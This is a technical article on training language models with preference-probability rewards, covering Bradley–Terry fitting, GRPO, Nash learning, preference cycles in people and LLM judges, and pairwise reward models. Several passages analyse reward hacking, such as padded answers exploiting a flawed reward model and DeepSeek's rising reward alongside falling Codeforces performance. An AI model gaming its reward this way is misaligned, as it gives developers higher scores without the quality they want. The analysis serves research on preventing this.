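# Preference-Probability Rewards: Training Language Models on the Chance of Beating Another Answer

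## What it means to use a preference probability as a reward

A preference-probability reward is a training signal for language models. It is the estimated chance that a judge would prefer a model's answer to another answer to the same prompt, so it lies between 0 and 1. The older and more common signal is a score with no upper limit, which a second model gives to a single answer without comparing it to another. Both signals are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

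Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a reward as it can, and someone has to specify that reward. This is easy for chess but hard for a task like giving helpful answers. People who can't write a formula for helpfulness can still read two answers and pick the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from such comparisons to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later.

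*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF for language models into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to score higher on the reward model. Developers now use RLHF alongside other kinds of training, notably reinforcement learning on maths and code problems whose answers a program can check.

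### From comparisons to scores

An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. A single pick is a 0 or a 1, and the preference probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) is what the picks would average over many annotators. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position. It averaged the four verdicts and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model for helpfulness.

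A scalar reward model boils such picks down to one number per answer, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model, adding a small output layer that produces a single number. What connects the numbers to the picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the score, the formula becomes

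P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed picks as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the training pairs. In an exercise from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two answers score 3.0 and 1.2, so the chance that the higher-scoring answer wins is σ(1.8) ≈ 0.858.

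The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningless without another score to compare it with.

The comparisons also determine large gaps only very loosely. During fitting, the gradient from one correctly ranked pair that widens its own gap is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. The better answer loses about 18 comparisons in 1,000 at a gap of 4 and about one in 3,000 at a gap of 8, and no one collects thousands of comparisons of the same two answers. Whether a fitted model puts an excellent answer 4 or 8 points ahead therefore depends partly on how it happens to generalise, but reinforcement learning on the raw score rewards the full gap.

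### Raising the score, and what goes wrong

The language model in training is called the policy, written π: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over answers. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ).

Here μ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. The number τ sets how strongly drift is penalised, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ). Each extra point of score therefore multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor, however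 high the score already is.

The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores outside that range are extrapolations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ties it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Harder optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual answers, where surface features such as length, flattery or a confident tone can dominate the score. DeepSeek-AI encountered this problem with its helpfulness model, when the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site,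 fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

### Advantages and GRPO

Policy gradient, the basic procedure for turning a reward into a policy update, samples an answer and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to some weight. Using the raw reward as the weight works badly. If all the scores for a prompt fall between 5 and 8, the update pushes up the log-probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, and the useful signal is only in how much the pushes differ. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. This reduces the noise. It does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, because the probabilities of all answers must still sum to 1.

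PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and learns to predict future reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

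No critic is needed. The group had 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Dividing by the standard deviation matters a good deal for bounded rewards, as the worked example below shows.

### Replacing the score with a probability

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the score altogether. Their preference model takes the prompt and both answers as input and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. They require only that the two directions of a comparison add up:

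P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x).

It follows that any answer has a probability of exactly 1/2 against itself.

A probability of winning needs somebody to win against. In this setting the opponent is a policy π′ that also writes answers to the prompt, and the reward for y is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over the answers y′ that π′ produces. The same answer can earn 0.9 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. (If a policy loses to no other policy more than half the time, it is a Nash equilibrium of this contest, which is the target Munos and colleagues aim for.)

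Training samples one answer y from the policy and one answer y′ from the opponent, then nudges the log-probability of y with the weight

P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)).

The reward is the probability P, and the baseline is 1/2. This is a natural baseline because y would earn 1/2 against itself, and because the average reward is 1/2 whenever the opponent is the current policy, since each pair of answers is counted in both orders and the two probabilities sum to 1. The trainer doesn't need to fit a critic or average over a group to get it. With a different opponent, subtracting 1/2 still doesn't change the expected gradient, but it reduces the noise less. If the policy beats its opponent 90% of the time, for example, training will push up nearly all of its answers.

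The last term is the KL penalty applied to a single answer. Suppose τ is 0.1 and P is 0.8. If the policy gives y twice the probability that the starting model did, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, about 0.07, and the weight is 0.23. When y is 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about 0.3 and the weight is about zero. Since P can't exceed 1, the weight is negative for any answer that has become more than about 148 (e⁵) times as likely, however strongly it is preferred. If a raw score replaced P, this threshold would rise with every point of score.

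### What saturation does to a large lead

The table below shows four answers from the policy whose scores lead that of one fixed opponent answer by 0, 2, 4 and 8, with each answer's probability of beating the opponent under Bradley–Terry. The last two columns give the answers' advantages when the four form a single GRPO group, first with the lead as the reward and then with the probability.

| Lead in score | Preference probability | GRPO advantage, from the lead | GRPO advantage, from the probability |
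|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.18 | −1.69 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.51 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.982 | +0.17 | +0.70 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | +1.52 | +0.79 |

Going from a lead of 4 to a lead of 8 adds 4 points of score but less than 0.02 of probability, a flattening called saturation. If the reward is the raw score, most of the upward push goes to the answer that leads by 8. If the reward is the probability, the answers that lead by 4 and 8 get almost the same upward push, and the strongest push in the group is the downward one on the answer that ties.

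In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reward, the sigmoid of the score difference from a reference answer, and they want it to flatten at high scores. A policy starts out close to the model that wrote the reference answers, so the score differences begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. They found hacking more likely at very high scores, where raising the score further adds little reward.

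Suppose the 4-point answer is genuinely good and the 8-point answer is the same text padded to score higher under a flawed reward model. Under the probability reward with τ = 0.1, the exact solution above shifts the odds towards the padded answer by a factor of about 1.2. Under the raw score, even with a penalty ten times as heavy, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. But if the policy has no genuine answer with a lead of 4 and must choose between a tie and the padded answer, padding adds 0.4997 to the reward, out of a possible 0.5. Saturation therefore removes most of the incentive to exaggerate an existing lead, but a hack that creates the lead still gets almost the full reward. Saturation also affects honest progress, since a real improvement from 4 to 8 raises the reward as little as a fake one does.

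GRPO can also undo the flattening. In a group of just two answers, with leads of 4 and 8, subtracting the mean and dividing by the (population) standard deviation gives −1 and +1, whether the rewards are 4 and 8 or 0.982 and 0.9997. When every answer in a group is on the flat part of the curve, the normalisation scales the tiny differences back up to full size. The weight used by Munos and colleagues is not divided this way, so the two answers would get 0.482 and 0.4997 before the penalty. Bounding the reward therefore doesn't by itself limit how strongly it affects training, which also depends on the update rule.

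### Bounded, relative, and free of a single score

The term "preference-probability reward" combines three properties that can occur separately. A reward can be bounded, so that no answer can receive more than some maximum. It can be relative, so that the same answer gets different rewards depending on which answer it is compared with. And it can be defined without assuming that each answer has an underlying score. All the combinations below exist, at least in theory.

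| Reward | Bounded | Relative to an opponent | Free of one score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(y) | no | no | no |
| r(y), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| r(y) − r(y′) | no | yes | no |
| σ(r(y) − r(y′)) | yes | yes | no |
| P(y ≻ y′) from a general preference model | yes | yes | yes |
| log-odds of that same P | no | yes | yes |

The row for the sigmoid of a score difference causes the most confusion because the sigmoid is a preference probability and looks just like the output of a general preference model, but it is computed from a scalar reward model. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points, then A leads C by 4, and the probability of A beating C must be 0.982, whatever annotators say about that pair. A general preference model could output 0.7 or 0.3, and at 0.3 the preferences would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

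The difference also shows up when the opponent changes. The sigmoid always rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher score earns a higher reward against every opponent and every mixture of opponents. A new opponent can change the gaps between rewards but not the order of the answers, so an answer that a flawed reward model ranks first stays first. With a general preference model, a new opponent can reverse the order, which may make the ranking better or worse.

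Munos and colleagues mention that optimising preferences directly, instead of a learned score, could avoid reward hacking. It is unclear which property in the table would provide this advantage. If it is boundedness, a rescaled score might do nearly as well with less computation. If it is the absence of a single score, applying a sigmoid to an ordinary reward model's output will not provide it.

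## Checking whether one score per answer is enough

A general preference model is worth the extra resources only if one score per answer can't fit the preferences it has to learn. Under Bradley–Terry, score gaps add up, so if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, the ranking still holds, but no scores match all three percentages. If it is 40%, the preferences are intransitive (they form a cycle), and no scores can produce a ranking that agrees with all three.

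*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) further divides the cyclic case by whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time. Preferences without a Condorcet winner always contain a cycle, but preferences with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, because the cycle may involve only the other answers.

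### Circles of policies and circles of answers

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three policies answer with numbers and the larger number wins. The policies draw uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Each match has nine equally likely pairings:

- {2, 4, 9} beats {1, 6, 8} in five of them, since 2 and 4 each beat the 1 and 9 beats everything.
- {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7} in five, since 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats everything.
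- {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9} in five, since 3 beats 2, while 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4.

So each policy beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability. The individual answers are still perfectly ordered, and one score per answer describes them well. If the score is ten times the number, the smallest gap gives a win probability of σ(10) ≈ 0.99995, and the policies still beat each other in a cycle. The example rules out one score per *policy*. All three policies average 5, so they tie on average score although none of their matches is a tie.

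The same nine numbers can also produce a cycle among answers. Munos and colleagues let three people score three answers:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person ranks the answers consistently, but persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly chosen person therefore prefers each answer to the next, and y₃ to y₁, with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. A single score per answer fails to represent the group's preferences here, even though it can represent each person's. A developer who pools the picks of many annotators can get such a cycle even if every annotator is consistent.

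### What Bradley–Terry learns when it is wrong

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores to cyclic preferences anyway, and Munos and colleagues work out what the scores will then mean. Suppose both answers in every training pair come from the same policy π, and the data are unlimited. The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to one answer's score is proportional to

π(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − P_BT(y ≻ π)],

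where P(y ≻ π) is the answer's true win rate against answers drawn from π and P_BT(y ≻ π) is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. If an answer wins more often than predicted, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit the bracket is zero for every answer that π can produce. The fitted model therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, though it may get every individual pair wrong. In the three-person example with equal sampling, every answer wins half the time on average, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 1/2 for pairs whose true probability is 2/3.

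If π produces one answer more often than the others, the averages change, and so do the scores. The table below gives the best-fitting scores when one answer makes up half the samples and the other two a quarter each.

| Answer sampled half the time | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Score of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| y₂ | +0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| y₃ | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0 |

Preferences are the same in every row. When y₂ is common, y₁ scores highest because it beats y₂. The model then predicts that y₁ beats y₃ 58% of the time, but y₃ actually beats y₁ 67% of the time. If a developer trains the policy towards y₁, collects new comparisons and refits the model, y₃ will score highest. Repeating the process with each new top answer will put y₂ first, then y₁ again.

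Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit differs from the true preferences, sampling the same answers with some other policy changes the gaps between their scores. A preference model that takes both answers as input avoids this problem in principle, because P(y ≻ y′ | x) doesn't depend on how often the pair comes up. With limited data, the model's accuracy still depends on which pairs it was trained on.

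The problem can arise even without a cycle. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, Bradley–Terry always ranks answers by their average win rate against the sampled answers. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. A is the Condorcet winner, but under equal sampling its average win rate is 0.57 (counting 1/2 against itself) and B's is 0.60, so B gets the highest score. If C makes up only a tenth of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A gets the highest score. Adding weak answers to a data set can therefore change which strong answer the reward model scores highest.

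Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. It only needs to put answers in the correct order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. This is a good argument if the reward model is used to pick the best of several sampled answers. It doesn't carry over fully to standard RLHF, where the KL-penalised solution multiplies an answer's odds by e^(r/τ) and so depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The argument also assumes that a true order exists, and there is none when preferences form a cycle.

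### When the scores are right but their average misleads

Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies. In another example from Munos and colleagues, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores of 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. An unconstrained policy should always answer y₂, which beats y₁ with probability 9/10 and y₃ with probability 9/11. But suppose policies must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. One such policy answers y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third. Another always answers y₃.

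The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69. Yet y₃ beats the mixture with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

The mixture's average includes the full size of y₂'s large score, but y₂'s chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 1. The margin is tiny here and grows with the scores. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ scored 0, 10 and 3, the mixture would still have the higher average score (3.33 against 3), but y₃ would win about 64% of the time.

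The restriction is less artificial than it looks, because a heavy KL penalty can impose something close to it. If the starting model gives y₁ twice as often as y₂, a large τ strongly penalizes changing that ratio.

The win rate isn't obviously the better objective in such cases. If y₂ really is far better than anything else, some users may happily accept ordinary answers the rest of the time. If the reward model is extrapolating when it scores y₂, the win rate limits how far an error in that score can shift the policy towards y₂. Either way, a general preference model would add nothing, because Bradley–Terry already gives the right probabilities. To use the win rate, the developer only has to change what the policy maximises, from the average score to the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over an opponent's answers.

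### Cycles in people

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible-looking rule that produces intransitive preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so if two applicants are within 3 points of each other, she hires the more experienced one. If three applicants' IQs rise by 2 points at each step while their experience falls, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, because those two differ by 4 points. An annotator who judges answers on accuracy, and on style when accuracy looks about equal, would be following the same kind of rule.

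To test this, Tversky used five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed each chance as the black sector of a disc, without a number, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern, and had each of them choose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One participant took the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight had majority choices that contained a cycle, and Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. He wanted to find out whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, so the study doesn't measure how common they are.

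Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute both the statistics and the inference. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, each time at whichever of two proposed places is closer to that day's classroom. Over many meetings she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although she always follows the same rule. This is the three-person example with days in place of people.

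Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that a person has some consistent ranking on every occasion but not always the same one. This requires

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

for every three options. In a cycle where each option beats the next with the same probability p, the left side is 3p − 1, so p can't exceed 2/3. Consistent rankings can thus generate the three-person example but no stronger cycle of that kind.

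By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants was significantly inconsistent. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants. Twelve broke the condition, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. One student showed significant violations, in two of the three sets. Low power doesn't seem to explain these results, since the test rejected the hypothesis in 77% of simulations in which it was false.

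People's preferences can form cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries on the same principle as the dice and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. There is still little evidence of cycles in choices that nobody designed to produce them.

Individual annotators are mostly consistent, but that doesn't help reward modelling much. A scalar reward model is fitted to pooled probabilities, and it can't reproduce a cycle in them, whether the cycle comes from one inconsistent annotator or three consistent ones who disagree. The source matters more for the remedy, since a developer could respond to disagreement by fitting a separate score for each group of annotators instead of abandoning scores.

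These experiments with gambles don't measure how often annotators' pooled preferences form cycles over answers to the same prompt. Ordinary preference data isn't enough to measure this either. Sun and colleagues point out that annotators typically compare a given answer with another only once, and detecting a cycle requires comparing all three pairs among three answers.

### Cycles in language-model judges

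Language-model judges are much cheaper to question repeatedly than human judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models now several generations old. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored answers from many language models. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four resulting probabilities for each pair. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The ranges below cover four trios of models, from clearly unequal to closely matched.

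| Judge | Intransitive triples, with ties | Intransitive triples, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98–8.45% | 0.25–2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87–22.86% | 0.25–1.99% |

The figures with ties count both cycles and triples in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Such triples occur whenever two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie rule, nearly every intransitive triple is a real cycle, and the rate stays below 3%.

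Other papers define circular triples differently. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a triple as circular even if the last comparison is a tie, while *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts only full cycles, separately for each document. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists several other measures in use, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

A poor judge can still have a low cycle rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of instructions when the answers were swapped, yet its averaged verdicts hardly ever formed a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that once the position effects cancel out, other fixed biases determine the verdicts, such as a preference for long answers. Such a bias can keep the cycle rate low, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never forms a cycle.

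Position bias seems to account for much of the intransitivity in GPT-4-Turbo. With the three most closely matched models, all its verdicts stayed the same on 217 instructions when the answers were swapped, and only one of those instructions produced intransitive verdicts. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 did (both counts include ties). This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of position bias, because close calls are the easiest for a swap to reverse and also the most likely to form a cycle through random error. Position bias also doesn't seem to be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with verdicts unaffected by the swap from 217 to 301, but intransitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153.

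Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged all verdicts over all instructions. When they kept one randomly chosen verdict per comparison, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. A cycle that disappears with more verdicts was probably noise. The choice of opponent still mattered. When each of the 20 models was the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

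The best evidence that noise is not the whole explanation comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. They then tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any model with one score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise meets this condition. They measured how far the rate at which A beats C fell short on average, and compared that with simulations from a single ranking with sampling noise.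 In nearly all cases, noise could not explain the shortfall. When they held wording and order fixed, the result was significant (p < 0.01) for every model and task.

In one example from Chawla and colleagues, the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They propose that such models behave like a mixture of several consistent rankings, as the professor does. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single one, but for Gemma 3 12B, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

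These results don't show how often cycles will occur in a reward signal. A shortfall can occur without a cycle, for example when A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The items compared also weren't competing answers to a prompt. The inconsistencies appeared even for city populations and half-lives, which have a correct order, so a stable pattern in a judge's verdicts can be a stable error rather than a preference.

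*Voting with the Graph* (2025) goes further and treats cycles mainly as measurement error to filter out, though it acknowledges that they can be genuine, for example when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. For closely matched answers, noise and position bias probably explain most of the cycles found in a single round of judging, but they don't explain all of them.

### Testing a given set of preferences

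A raw cycle rate means little until a developer knows how many cycles chance would produce. If the judge gives one verdict per pair, independently, the probability that A, B and C form a cycle is

P(A ≻ B) P(B ≻ C) P(C ≻ A) + P(B ≻ A) P(C ≻ B) P(A ≻ C).

The table works this out for preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so that every cycle is an accident.

| P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) | P(A ≻ C) | Triples that cycle by chance |
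|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2% |

A 15% cycle rate would be unremarkable if the answers were similar in quality, but a warning sign if they were very unequal. Under Bradley–Terry, the two terms of the formula are always equal, so chance cycles should run in both directions equally often. Tversky used a similar check. Random choices should have produced violations in both directions, but all the violations he found ran in the direction he had predicted.

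A practical test could go like this:

1. Take prompts like those used in training and sample three answers to each from the policy that the reward will train. Answers from other sources may be further apart and hide the problem.
2. Judge all three pairs in both orders, at least ten times per order. Vary the labels and wording for a language-model judge, and use different annotators for a human panel. Twenty verdicts leave a standard error of about 0.11, so a 60% preference will still look much like a tie.
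3. Average the two orders and count only full cycles, leaving out ties.
4. Fit one score per answer, plus a term for position, and simulate the same number of verdicts from the fitted probabilities. Repeat this a thousand times to get the range of cycle rates that noise and position bias would produce.
5. Judge the triples that cycled again, from scratch. An accidental cycle will usually vanish or reverse, whereas a stable one will return in the same direction.

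If the observed rate falls within the simulated range, cycles probably don't hurt an ordinary scalar reward model much. Predicting P(A ≻ C) from the other two pairs and comparing it with the measured rate is still useful, because it can detect the case above in which B outscored A without any cycle.

If stable cycles remain, the next step is to check whether each affected prompt still has a Condorcet winner. If it does, a scalar model may be good enough, provided it gives that answer the top score. If it doesn't, there is no single best answer to train towards (a Nash equilibrium would mix several), and the developer needs either separate scores for different groups of annotators or a general preference model. Someone should read the cyclic triples before making that choice, because a cycle may come from a judge's mistake, such as confusion about half-lives, and a model that reproduces the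 mistake is no improvement.

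## Building and testing a model that compares two answers

Unlike a scalar reward model, a pairwise reward model usually reads both answers before it outputs anything. It can therefore detect a step that one answer includes and the other leaves out, and its outputs can form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). But the order in which the two answers appear also affects the result, which introduces a new source of error.

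### Four designs

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced a comparison model, later known as PairRM, to pick the best of 11 language models' answers to a prompt. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. It is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text. The prompt and both answers go in as one sequence, with a special marker before each part, so the words of one answer can influence how the network represents the other. A small output network reads the vectors at the markers and gives each answer a score that is valid only for that pairing. The difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that the first answer is better. Because an answer's score can change with the answer it is compared to, the model can represent a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

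The original training labels came from automatic text-similarity measures, not from people. For each of 100,000 prompts, the winner of a pair was whichever answer they rated closer to a stored good answer. Applying σ to the difference between the model's two scores gives a number between 0 and 1, but with these labels that number doesn't estimate the share of people who would prefer the answer. A developer who wants a preference probability has to train or recalibrate the model on human comparisons.

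A language model can do the same job without a new output network. The developer puts the prompt and both answers into a question such as "Is the first response better?" and takes the model's probability that the next token (a word or piece of a word) is "yes". If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, this probability is σ(z_yes − z_no), where the z's are the model's raw outputs for the two tokens. The formula looks like Bradley–Terry, but each z depends on both answers. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the tokens "A" and "B" instead. It first trains the model to write two answers to a prompt, which requires no preference labels.

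Some models reason before they give a verdict. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this at length. A stronger reasoning model wrote ten analyses of each human-labelled pair, and the researchers kept the longest one that reached the human verdict. They trained the Llama model to imitate these analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each correct verdict.

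The model's reasoning ends in a verdict, and converting verdicts into a probability takes extra work. Once the model has concluded that A is better, the probability of the token "A" is likely to be close to 1, even if another attempt would have favoured B. Sampling several verdicts and taking the share that favours A is safer, but even 16 samples give only a rough estimate.

A model's reasoning may also be worse than its verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. In most of the models tested, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and in one 7-billion-parameter model 44% did. The test counts a critique as flawed when it differs too much from the human one, so it probably penalises some valid reasons the annotator didn't mention. A guess between two answers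 is right half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces lucky guesses. This is less of a problem in maths, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer.

### Cycles without reading two answers together

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles with a model that reads each answer separately, as a scalar reward model does. Instead of one number, it outputs a vector with an even number of coordinates. For answers y and y′ with vectors v and v′, the score is

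s(y ≻ y′ | x) = ⟨Rv, v′⟩, with P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(s).

R rotates each pair of coordinates by a quarter turn, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In two dimensions, with v = (a, b) and v′ = (a′, b′), the score is ab′ − ba′. Swapping the answers reverses the score's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two answers' probabilities of winning add up to 1.

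When both vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to v′. Suppose A points to 0°, B to 120° and C to 240°. The turns from A to B, B to C and C back to A are each 120°. Since sin 120° ≈ 0.866 and σ(0.866) ≈ 0.70, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time.

The same model handles preferences that have a ranking but don't fit Bradley–Terry. With A at 0°, B at 80° and C at 160°, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, but A beats C only 58% of the time. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require 88%. If the restriction on vector length is removed, the model includes Bradley–Terry as a special case, because the score reduces to r − r′ when every vector has the form (r, 1).

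Vectors of length 1 would keep every score between −1 and 1, so no answer could win more than 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small network that uses the prompt to set a scale for each pair of coordinates. With a scale of 4, each answer in the example cycle beats the next 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that vectors with 2k coordinates can represent any pattern of preferences among k answers. Their experiments used two to eight coordinates.

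The test for cycles used specially built data sets in which, for example, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The embedding model got every comparison right, while Bradley–Terry models got 50–63%. Bradley–Terry models give each answer a single score, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so they could not have exceeded 67%. The experiment shows that the design can learn cycles, but it does not show whether ordinary preference data contains enough of them to matter.

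Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When both started from a 2-billion-parameter model, the best embedding model scored 82.3% and the scalar one 74.9%. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter starting model, the gap shrank to 91.9% versus 90.6%. Cycles can't explain these gains, because a cycle needs at least three answers and each prompt has only two. The larger vector output may simply be easier to train.

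The embedding model can't compare the two answers directly, because the network compresses each one separately into a few numbers before the model combines the two vectors.

### What K answers cost

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every sampled answer, so the number of model calls matters. In the table, a model that reads two answers together is assumed to read them in both orders, and a reasoning model is assumed to give m verdicts per order.

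| Design | Calls to compare all pairs of K answers | For K = 8 | Calls to compare K answers with one fixed answer | For K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | K | 8 | K + 1 | 9 |
| Skew-symmetric embedding | K | 8 | K + 1 | 9 |
| PairRM | K(K − 1) | 56 | 2K | 16 |
| Yes/no token | K(K − 1) | 56 | 2K | 16 |
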